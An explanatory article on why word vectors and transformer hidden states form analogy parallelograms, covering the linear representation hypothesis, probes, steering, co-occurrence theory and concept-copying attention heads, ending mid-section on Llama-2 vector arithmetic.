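# Linear directions for analogy, composition and generalisation in transformer embedding spaces

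## What does it mean for a direction to encode a transformation?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. Some changes of meaning seem to correspond to fixed steps between points. In the best-known example, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 for an earlier kind of network, the step from "man" to "woman" was nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Researchers have since found similar steps from countries to capitals, from present to past tense and from English words to French ones. They say that a direction encodes a transformation when the same step works for every pair.

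If this held in general, someone could work out the step from a few known pairs, add it to a new word's embedding and predict the result without following the billions of multiplications in between. But saying that a direction encodes a transformation involves several claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores one embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of six models that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

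The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. After each layer the model holds a new vector for every token position: the hidden state. By this stage "bank" near "river" and "bank" near "loan" have different vectors, because the layers have mixed in information from the surrounding words. A layer never overwrites the vector it receives. It adds to it, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts in one line:

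h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state of one token after layer l, and a(l) and f(l) are the outputs of the layer's two parts, attention and feedforward. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, stress that these additions let one split a hidden state, and even the final prediction, into the contributions of single components. The formula leaves out normalisation, a step that rescales the vectors, so the arithmetic in a real model is slightly more complicated.

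The attention part consists of several attention heads. Each head gives every available position a weight, applies a linear transformation to the hidden state there, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the hidden state at the current position. In "The capital of Greece is", attention can carry information about Greece to the last word, where the model has to produce the answer. The feedforward part works on each position alone. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Because that function is non-linear, adding the same vector to two different hidden states can have different effects on later computation.

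After the last layer, the unembedding step scores every token as a possible next word. Each token has an unembedding vector u, which in some models is the same as its embedding. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product h · u, where h is the final hidden state. The token's probability of being the next word is proportional to exp(h · u).

### Four words on graph paper

Suppose "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 3), "king" at (4, 1) and "queen" at (4, 3.2). The offset between two words is the difference of their vectors, so the offset from man to woman is (0, 2). Adding this to king gives (4, 3). Queen is 0.2 from that point, and the next nearest word, king, is 2 away. The four words therefore pass the parallelogram test. An analogy "A is to B as C is to D" passes this test if D is the nearest word to B minus A plus C. The offset from king to queen is (0, 2.2), which is 10% longer than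 the offset from man to woman, so the four points form only an approximate parallelogram.

Work on word vectors usually measures nearness by angle instead of distance. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The offsets (0, 2) and (0, 2.2) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 because they differ only in length. Distance and angle can rank words very differently. Of the four words, man is the farthest from (4, 3), yet its cosine similarity with that point is 0.990, second only to queen's 0.9995.

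An operation that adds the same vector to every input, such as "add (0, 2)", is a translation in the geometric sense. An affine map, x → Wx + b, multiplies the input by a matrix W and then adds a vector b. A translation is the special case in which W is the identity matrix. A relation can be exactly affine without having a common offset. For example, the map that doubles every vector is affine, but the offset it gives each word is that word's own vector, so the offset differs between words.

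### Three claims that share a name

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a concept linear. The offset claim is that all pairs with the same relation have offsets that point in nearly the same direction. The readout claim is that a linear classifier can detect from a vector h whether a property is present. For some list of weights w, the dot product w · h is above a threshold when the property is present and below it otherwise. The intervention claim is that adding a vector to the hidden state changes the corresponding property of the model's output without changing unrelated properties. For example, when Park and colleagues added a male-to-female vector to Llama-2's final hidden state for the prompt "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next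 word.

Two-dimensional examples show that the offset claim and the readout claim can each hold without the other. If man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3), brother at (1, 4) and sister at (1, 6), both offsets are (0, 2), so the offset claim holds exactly. But the male and female words alternate along a vertical line, which a straight decision boundary can cross only once, so no linear classifier can separate them. In a second example, man is at (1, 1), woman at (4, 3), king at (4, 1) and queen at (1, 3). The female words lie above height 2 and the male words below it, so a linear classifier can separate them, but the offsets are (3, 2) and (−3, 2), with a cosine similarity of −0.38.

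Even that last number depends on the scale of the axes. If we shrink the horizontal axis tenfold, the same two offsets have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while the classifier works exactly as before. Training does not determine which scale is right. Park and colleagues point out that one can multiply all unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix, undo the change in the final hidden states, and get the same probabilities for every word. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that cosine similarity always depends on a choice of geometry that the hypothesis does not specify. They also argue that an offset and a classifier's weights are different kinds of mathematical object. In the example above, the horizontal part of an offset shrinks with the axis, but the classifier's horizontal weight has to grow tenfold to give the same scores.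 Both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers, so it is easy to use one as if it were the other.

For example, suppose a network writes the feature "cat" into its vectors by adding (1, 0) and the feature "happy" by adding (1, 1). A text with both gets (2, 1). The weights (1, −1) recover "cat" exactly and the weights (0, 1) recover "happy" exactly, although neither the writing directions nor the reading directions are at right angles. If someone now adds the cat-reading weights (1, −1) to the vector to make the text more about cats, the cat reading rises by 2, but the happy reading also falls by 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a similar case to distinguish linear representation (the network adds features in as vectors) from linear accessibility (a linear classifier can get them out). They prove that storing m features, of which at most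 k are active at once, takes on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions if any decoding method is allowed, while linear readout needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of k.

A classifier can find information in a hidden state, but neither it nor a plot of the vectors can show whether the model uses that information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Google's Gemma-2-9B, which had to label factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer wrongly. A linear classifier could tell from the hidden state at layer 20 whether a statement was true. The team split that hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, then removed small groups of features and measured how often the answer flipped. Removing features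 that had a large weight in the classifier, but were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive, flipped about 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped between 13% and 27%, depending on how many the team removed. The gap was narrower on statements not used for the ranking, at 8.5% against 12.2%. The classifier's features therefore do affect the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

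Park and colleagues prove that the three claims are connected under a suitable measure of angle, which they call the causal inner product. But the proof concerns the final hidden state, which the unembedding acts on directly. Earlier layers are followed by non-linear computation, so the proof does not cover them.

### Strong, weak and testable forms

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in their vector space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They adopt Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features that a network uses are directions, and a weak form, in which some are.

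The strong form is easy to test and is false, since several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak form is hard to test because whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that the hypothesis only covers some features and this was never one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that the question of whether the hypothesis is true has no answer as it stands. A claim becomes testable only once it specifies a model, a location in that model (usually a layer), a feature and a dataset. It then holds if some affine map from the hidden state predicts the feature on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses the representation to produce its output is a separate question, and testing it requires an intervention.

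Results change a great deal with each of these conditions. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly answered 75% of the questions correctly on one set of word analogies and under 30% on a larger set called BATS. The definition of the feature can matter as much as the dataset. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its hidden states. Linear classifiers trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which on its own would have suggested a non-linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead had to tell the pieces of the player about to move from those of the opponent.

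The proofs cover the last layer, but experiments on sentiment, political leaning and truthfulness mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as unexplained. The best layer also depends on the purpose. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which studies multimodal models, reports that adding a vector tends to work best before the layer where a property is easiest to read, while the output token is not yet settled. One model, MiniCPM, was an exception, with the best layer for adding vectors late in the network.

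The definition accepts any affine map, so the relation between countries and capitals could count as linear even if the offset from country to capital were different for every country. To tell when adding a constant vector is enough, we still need to check whether the offsets match.

### What the common tools can show

The simplest way to get a direction is to average the hidden states of inputs that have a property and subtract the average for inputs that lack it. This always returns a vector, even if the individual offsets point in different directions, so the vector alone supports none of the three claims. It becomes evidence for the offset claim when the individual offsets align with it. Park and colleagues checked this by comparing each word pair's offset with the average of the other pairs' offsets, so that a pair's own offset could not inflate the match.

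A least-squares fit finds the map that minimises the sum of squared distances between predicted and actual vectors. If the map may only be a translation, the answer is the mean of the offsets, which is (0, 2.1) for the four words on graph paper. If it may be any affine map, the fit must also determine a matrix, which has almost 17 million entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. A few dozen word pairs are too few to determine these entries, so a good fit on the training pairs means little. Researchers test such maps on new pairs, often by faithfulness, the share of inputs on which the map gives the same top answer as the model itself. A faithful affine map shows that the relation is affine, but it supports the offset claim only if a translation does about as well.

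A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states with known labels, and its results are evidence about the readout claim. A probe with enough freedom may succeed by learning the task from its own training data, so John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 to compare it with the same probe run on a control task. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a non-linear probe can find.

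Probes and differences of means can detect a concept about equally well but differ in how well they change a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. For detection, the probe scored 0.940 and the difference of means 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same vectors were added to hidden states to bring the concept into the model's text, the difference of means scored 0.239 out of 2 and the probe 0.098. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

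The logit lens is a readout that needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which tokens score highest. If the correct answer ranks first, that is evidence for a narrow version of the readout claim, namely that the answer is already present in the form the output step uses. The lens often fails in early layers, where the same information may be encoded in other directions.

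Activation patching tests which hidden states affect a model's output. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a study by Kevin Meng and colleagues on the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Meng's team ran the model normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then copied single hidden states from the normal run into the noisy one. If a copied state brought "Seattle" back, that layer and position carried information the answer depended on. This locates a cause but doesn't show that it is a direction, because the copy replaces the whole vector. Patching supports the intervention claim only if it swaps just the part of the hidden state that lies along one direction.

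Steering directly tests the intervention claim. The experimenter adds a steering vector v to the hidden state, h → h + αv, and looks at the output. The strength α needs tuning, which can make results look better than they are. Nadaf, for example, tried at least eight strengths at every layer and reported the best. Wu and colleagues found that larger values of α steadily made the models worse at following the user's instruction. Successful steering also shows only that adding the vector is enough to change the output. The model may use a different mechanism to produce the same behaviour without steering.

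Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks, such as antonyms, plurals and capitals, in six models. He steered with function vectors, which are taken from a model's activations on prompts with worked examples and make the model do the same task when added to its activations on other prompts. He expected to find tasks where the lens could recover the answer but steering failed. This happened in 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 others, steering worked although the lens could not recover the answer at any layer, and in 5 of those a small non-linear classifier could not recover it either. Different scoring rules may explain part of the gap. Steering usually counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens had to rank the right token among its top ten for the next position.

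## Why do word vectors form parallelograms?

Psychologists proposed the parallelogram as a model of analogy forty years before word2vec. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals. Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different each pair of animals was, and a scaling program had positioned the animals so that the distances fitted the ratings. For a problem such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", Rumelhart and Abrahamson predicted that people would prefer the answer closest to the point pig − rat + goat. They gave 35 students 30 problems made from randomly drawn animals, with four possible answers each. The closest answer received 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

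The theory also implies that, for a given set of options, people's choices depend only on the point that completes the parallelogram. "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" lead to almost the same point, so people who see the same options should choose similarly. A second experiment, with 12 such pairs of problems and 44 people, supported this.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson also placed eight kinship terms on the corners of a cube. Its three axes represent sex, generation, and whether a relative is in the direct line or a side branch, so the step from son to daughter is the same as the step from uncle to aunt. They chose these positions by hand, but later work showed that word vectors learned from ordinary text can form a similar arrangement.

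### From counts to vectors

Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec in 2013, and Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning followed with GloVe a year later. Both methods learn a vector for each word only from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. The test set in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) made analogies a standard way to evaluate such vectors. It has 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and comparatives. An answer is correct only if the nearest word is the expected one, and synonyms are marked wrong. Mikolov's team made the questions by combining entries from short lists. For example, a list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions.

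Neither method trains on analogies, so the parallelograms need an explanation. Word2vec gives every word two vectors: w for when it is the word in focus, and c for when it appears in the context of another word, meaning within a few words of it. Training raises the dot product w · c for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs, of which there are k for each real one. The result is closely related to a statistic called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

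PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if the two words were independent. If each word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the pair has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the words occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that word2vec's training objective is optimal when w · c = PMI − log k for every pair of words, where w and c are the word and context vectors, PMI is the pair's pointwise mutual information, and k is the number of negative samples. GloVe fits w · c to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count minus a learned number for each of the two words, which is a slightly more flexible version of the same target. Vectors with a few hundred dimensions can only approximate these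 values for a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

If we subtract the equation for "king" from the one for "queen", log k cancels. For any context word c,

(queen − king) · c = PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c) = log [ p(c | queen) / p(c | king) ]

The offset from king to queen reflects how much more likely each context word is to appear near "queen" than near "king". If every context word has the same ratio for "woman" and "man", then the two offsets have the same dot product with every context vector. The offsets must then be equal, as long as the context vectors span the whole space. Pennington and colleagues had suggested this link between ratios and analogies as an intuition. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) proved it in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* for word2vec vectors that reproduce the PMI values exactly.

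### Two ways to state the condition

Ethayarajh and colleagues also state the condition using only the words in the analogy. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), and show that under their assumptions the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as this quantity rises. Because opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, king and queen must have the same shifted PMI as man and woman, and king and man must have the same shifted PMI as queen and woman. The four word vectors must also lie in one plane.

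The assumptions are demanding. The vectors must reproduce the PMI values exactly, each word's context vector must be a scaled copy of its main vector, and all words in the analogy must be equally likely to appear in their own context. In trained vectors, the correlation between shifted PMI and squared distance is only a little above 0.5 in magnitude.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, argue that several of these assumptions fail and start from paraphrase instead. A word paraphrases a set of words if it tends to appear with the same context words as the whole set together. For example, "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal". The standard analogy requires {queen, man} to paraphrase {king, woman}. Allen and Hospedales prove that the vector for queen then equals king − man + woman plus explicit error terms. One term measures how inexact the paraphrase is. The others measure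 how strongly the words within each pair depend on one another, and they largely cancel if the dependence is similar in both pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that there is no systematic evidence that this mapping holds in practice.

Both results trace the parallelograms to a pattern in word counts, but neither explains why the counts of a real language should have that pattern.

### Words as lists of attributes

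Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the pattern from an assumption about what words are. In their model, a word is a list of d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal and female or male. The possible words are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, as in the kinship example. The main assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. Let M(i, j) be the ratio p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)), whose logarithm is the PMI. Each attribute contributes one factor to this ratio:

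M(i, j) = P₁(i, j) × P₂(i, j) × … × P_d(i, j)

In the simplest case, both values of every attribute are equally common. The factor for attribute k is then 1 + s_k if the two words agree on it and 1 − s_k if they differ, where the strength s_k lies between 0 and 1. Changing a word's gender changes only the gender factor, so p(c | queen) / p(c | king) equals p(c | woman) / p(c | man).

That would be enough if the vectors had unlimited dimensions and fitted the PMI perfectly. The model also lets us calculate what happens when they don't. The K-dimensional word vectors whose dot products best reproduce M are built from the eigenvectors of M with the K largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Each eigenvector contains one number per word, so it can serve as one coordinate of the word vectors.

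Because M is built from independent factors, its eigenvectors are products as well. In the simplest case, one eigenvector has the same value for all words, and d others each represent a single attribute, for example with +1 for every female word and −1 for every male one. The rest are products of two or more attributes. The product of royalty and gender, for example, is +1 for queen and man and −1 for king and woman. Apart from a common factor, each eigenvalue is the product of the strengths of its eigenvector's attributes.

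Word vectors form perfect parallelograms when each coordinate depends on a single attribute, because changing gender then moves every word by the same amount. Coordinates that represent the product of two attributes break the parallelograms. For example, changing male to female raises the product of royalty and gender for a royal word but lowers it for a commoner word.

Taking the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, which removes the product coordinates. Each attribute then contributes its own term, which a single coordinate reproduces up to a constant. The matrix log M therefore has rank at most d + 1, and the analogies hold exactly whatever the strengths are. Korchinski and colleagues show that this remains true if one value of an attribute is rarer than the other.

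### A case with two attributes

Suppose royalty has strength 0.4 and gender has strength 0.1. King and queen share royalty but differ in gender, so they occur together 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26 times as often as expected by chance. Queen and man differ in both, so they occur together only 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 times as often as expected by chance. If a stands for royalty and b for gender, the raw matrix M gives each word the coordinates (1, 0.632a, 0.316b, 0.2ab). The last three coefficients are the square roots of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.1.

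| Word | a | b | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | +1 | +1 | (1, 0.632, 0.316, 0.2) |
| king | +1 | −1 | (1, 0.632, −0.316, −0.2) |
| man | −1 | −1 | (1, −0.632, −0.316, 0.2) |
| woman | −1 | +1 | (1, −0.632, 0.316, −0.2) |
| queen − king + man | | | (1, −0.632, 0.316, 0.6) |

The sum in the last row, queen − king + man, agrees with woman in the first three coordinates but differs from it by 0.8 in the fourth, so its distance from woman is 0.8. Its distance from man is 0.75. The nearest word is therefore man, which is already one of the words in the sum.

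Dropping the fourth coordinate makes the analogy exact. Limiting the vectors to three dimensions would drop it automatically, since this coordinate, the product of royalty and gender, has the smallest eigenvalue. But this depends on the strengths of the attributes. With three attributes of strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two has strength 0.72 and so ranks above the third attribute. Keeping enough dimensions to include the third attribute then also keeps the product.

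Taking logarithms first avoids the problem. The coordinates become (0.651a, 0.317b), apart from a constant that all words share, and queen − king + man exactly equals woman.

### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues checked these predictions with co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia for 10,000 words. They used Mikolov's full set of 19,544 analogies, which they divided into 13 families instead of the original 14 types. Vectors made from log M always completed more analogies than vectors made from M. Their accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off.

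The model also explains why analogies still worked in a 2020 experiment by Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos, who removed from the training text every sentence containing both members of a pair such as king and queen. In the model, a word's position depends on how often it occurs near every other word, and the removed pairs are a tiny part of that. With 8 attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the matrix, of which only 256 belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on the Wikipedia counts by setting the entries for related pairs to zero, first one family at a time and then all together, and accuracy hardly fell.

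Real languages don't have a word for every combination of attributes. One experiment tested whether this matters by taking a model with 12 attributes, keeping a random 15% of the words and adding noise to the counts. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. With too many dimensions, however, the extra coordinates are mostly noise and the parallelograms eventually break down.

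These tests support the model's predictions about analogies, but they don't measure whether the attributes of real words act independently. The model also leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that apply only within a category.

### The excluded words

In the worked example, the raw matrix gave man instead of woman. Most analogy tests would have counted this as a success because they exclude the three query words, here queen, king and man, which leaves woman as the only possible answer.

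The same thing happens with real vectors. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran Mikolov's analogy questions on word2vec vectors and allowed every word as an answer, including the three in the question. For "A is to B as C is to what?", the word nearest to B − A + C was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%.

If the offset from A to B is as long as the offset from C to D, the landing point is closer to D than to C only if the cosine similarity of the two offsets is above 0.5. In the example, the similarity is 0.43. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the usual score into one part for the similarity of the offsets and another for the distance between C and D. For real vectors, the first part is typically too small to outweigh the second, so C scores higher than D.

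Linzen tested whether the score still reflects the offsets when the query words are excluded. Choosing the nearest neighbour of C, without using A or B, answered 70% of the plural questions correctly, because "bananas" is close to "banana". Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45%. Over all questions, the normal method scored 60% and the nearest neighbour of C scored 24%. The offset therefore contributes, but far less in some categories than the normal method's score suggests.

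Linzen also asked the questions in reverse. The offset from B to A is the offset from A to B with the opposite sign, so a test that measured only offsets would give the same accuracy in both directions. Accuracy was 69% from city to state but 17% from state to city. Reversing the capital-to-country questions also lowered accuracy, from 90% to 53%. That relation is one-to-one, so the drops can't be explained only by many cities sharing a state. Across categories, the change in accuracy closely followed the change for the method that ignores the offset.

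A set of vectors can score higher than another but give weaker evidence for parallelograms. Linzen compared three sets of vectors, and the one trained on the narrowest context had the lowest accuracy (53%) but the largest lead over the nearest-neighbour method (42 percentage points).

Results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe's sharp drop in accuracy on the larger BATS test, which is less surprising given Linzen's breakdown of Mikolov's test by category. With the same vectors, accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% across the test's 14 categories, and questions about the capitals of the world make up 23% of the set. BATS, which Anna Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016, contains different relations. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) adds that the offset method does worse when the related words are less similar to each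 other, and that models are generally less accurate on relations of meaning than on relations of grammar.

### Do people judge analogies by parallelograms?

Rumelhart and Abrahamson had tested their theory only on animal names. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, extended the test to ten types of relation, such as part and whole, cause and effect, and opposites. They asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7, and collected ratings for more than 5,000 comparisons. They then checked how well the similarity of the offsets in word2vec and GloVe predicted these ratings. Cosine similarity worked best for relations such as soldier and gun, where one word names a person and the other a tool. It failed completely for synonyms and opposites. The distance between offsets worked better for opposites,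 so no single measure suited all the relations.

Their other two experiments were designed to test any theory that compares fixed vectors. The distance between two offsets is the same in both directions, but people's ratings sometimes depended on the order. The team presented 500 comparisons in both orders, with about 50 ratings for each, and found a significant difference in 77, compared with about 25 expected by chance. People rated the relations 4.76 on average when they saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run", but 2.36 in the opposite order. Perhaps people who see "angry : smile" first think of something that an angry person doesn't want to do, while those who see "exhausted : run" first think of running as a cause of exhaustion.

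Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, so if X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, X cannot be very far from Z. Chen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of three word pairs to test this. "Nurse : patient" goes well with "mother : baby", and "mother : baby" goes well with "frog : tadpole", but "nurse : patient" does not go with "frog : tadpole". Across the sets, the two kinds of good match averaged 5.44 and 5.43 on a seven-point scale of quality, and the third combination averaged 2.99. The similarities computed from word2vec and GloVe showed no such difference. Better training could not fix this as long as each word has only one vector. A model whose vectors change with context could avoid this problem, since "mother" need not have the same vector in both analogies.

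In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) defend the older theory on different grounds. They suspected that parallelograms describe good analogies, and that people often fail to produce good ones. They asked each of six language models for 40 answers to each of 846 analogy problems that people had answered in an earlier study. 390 people rated 4,048 completed analogies, again on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers from five of the six models received significantly higher average ratings than the human answers, although the largest gap was only 0.18 points.

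The models outperformed people mainly on problems where the models' answers formed better parallelograms in GloVe's vector space. Each standard deviation of this geometric advantage went with an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in the rating advantage. Answers that were only more similar to the third word, C, brought no such benefit. The models' lead vanished when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, which suggests that it came from the many weak, less common answers people gave. But even among the most frequent answers, those that formed better parallelograms received better ratings.

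The parallelogram rule misses some of the answers people give. When Liu and colleagues ranked GloVe's 2.2 million words by each rule, the top 0.1% contained 78% of human answers under the parallelogram rule and 84% under the rule that uses only similarity to C. The parallelogram rule did better down to about the 33rd place. The team then adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit 123,454 other analogies. This raised the share of human answers ranked first from 4.8% to 9.8%, and the correlation with people's ratings from 0.16 to 0.24.

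A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings, so the support is modest. It also does not answer the objections of 2017, because the raters always compared the second pair with the first and the study did not test for order effects. The study also does not show that the language models themselves use parallelograms, because GloVe predicted the ratings better than the hidden states of the four open models did.

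### Categories within categories

Korchinski and colleagues assume that attributes vary independently, but many do not. For example, a word can only have the attribute "bird" if it also has the attribute "animal". Nava and Wyart extend the account to such hierarchies in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026). They use WordNet, a database that links each concept to a more general one, and assume that words separated by fewer links occur together more often. In their counts, co-occurrence in excess of chance falls roughly exponentially with the number of links.

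From this they prove that the leading eigenvectors sort words from coarse to fine. In a tree with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom, the first eigenvector depends only on a word's level. The second separates everything under plant from everything under animal. The next two separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Nava and Wyart compared the predicted directions with word2vec vectors for many trees of 15 words and found that they agreed far better than when the labels were shuffled. The unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma 2B, a transformer, showed the same pattern.

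Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly at right angles to the general concept's own vector. They argued that this helps a language model change one without disturbing the other. Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence model produces nearly the same right angles without assuming anything about how a language model uses its vectors.

The same statistics that produce a common offset for gender do not produce one for the relation between a category and its members. For example, the offsets from plant to flower and from animal to bird have a cosine similarity of only 0.03 at the decay rate that Nava and Wyart fitted to the organism tree.

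## Do the hidden states of a language model form parallelograms?

Word2vec has one vector per word, so testing an analogy takes one subtraction and one addition. In a transformer, it is less obvious which vector to use. Embeddings belong to tokens, and many words are split into several tokens. Meta's Llama-2 (2023), for example, splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no embedding for the whole word. Input vectors can also contain little information about meaning. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) tested the input vectors of several early language models on Mikolov's analogy questions. They matched or beat GloVe on the grammar questions but did very badly on the questions about meaning. Vectors computed only from the letters of each word showed a similar pattern, so spelling alone is enough to answer most of the grammar questions.

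Hidden states are a better place to look for a word's meaning than token embeddings, because the layers have combined the word's tokens. But a hidden state also contains much other information. For "boat", it may include that the word starts with b, rhymes with "coat" and is singular, along with its position and the words before it. Different layers may also store the same information in different directions.

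This extra information can spoil an analogy even when the meanings form a perfect parallelogram. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is 1 for capitals and 0 for countries, the second is 1 for Chinese places and 0 for Greek ones, and the third is the position of the word's first letter in the alphabet. Greece is at (0, 0, 7), Athens at (1, 0, 1), China at (0, 1, 3) and Beijing at (1, 1, 2). Athens − Greece + China gives (1, 1, −3), which is 5 away from Beijing but only 4.1 away from Athens. If we delete the third coordinate, the result equals Beijing's vector.

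### Heads that copy meaning and heads that copy spelling

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the model's own attention heads to choose which directions of a real hidden state to delete, since these are not known in advance. Each head transforms the hidden states it reads with a fixed matrix, the product of its output and value matrices. If a head copies the meanings of words, its matrix should keep meaning and discard most other information.

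Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) had found such heads a few months earlier in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, which studied how four language models repeat text. Their prompts contained a string of random tokens, a name of several tokens, and then the same random string again. At the end of the second string, the model should start repeating the name. They copied one head's output at this point into a run on a prompt with a different first half, where the model had no name to repeat, and checked whether the probability of the name's second token rose. A head that raises this probability probably carries the whole name and not just the next token. They called these concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, which copy the literal text, they used random tokens instead of names and measured the probability of the next token.

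The two groups of heads barely overlap. In Llama-2-7b, replacing the outputs of the meaning-copying heads with their averages made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Doing the same to the spelling-copying heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 of these heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat word for word. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, but the results of disabling spelling-copying heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

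The meaning these heads copy seems to be independent of language. In *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) took the heads' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". This worked best with the top 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, with a success rate of almost 40%, which is close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese.

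### Athens − Greece + China

To get a vector for each word, Feucht and colleagues put the same short prefix before every word in a task. For capitals, they gave Llama-2-7b "She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece" and so on. The prefix provides context about what kind of word follows. Without it, accuracy was slightly higher on common capitals but much lower on currencies, perhaps because a word like "real" is not clearly a currency on its own. They used the hidden state of the word's last token, since earlier research suggests that models assemble the meaning of a multi-token word there.

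They then added up the matrices of the 80 heads that scored highest for copying meaning:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Here V and O are the value and output matrices of each head, and L is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix because the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. The test multiplies every word's hidden state by L and checks whether L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China is closer to L·Beijing than to L times any other word in the task. A second matrix, made the same way from the top 80 spelling-copying heads, serves as a comparison.

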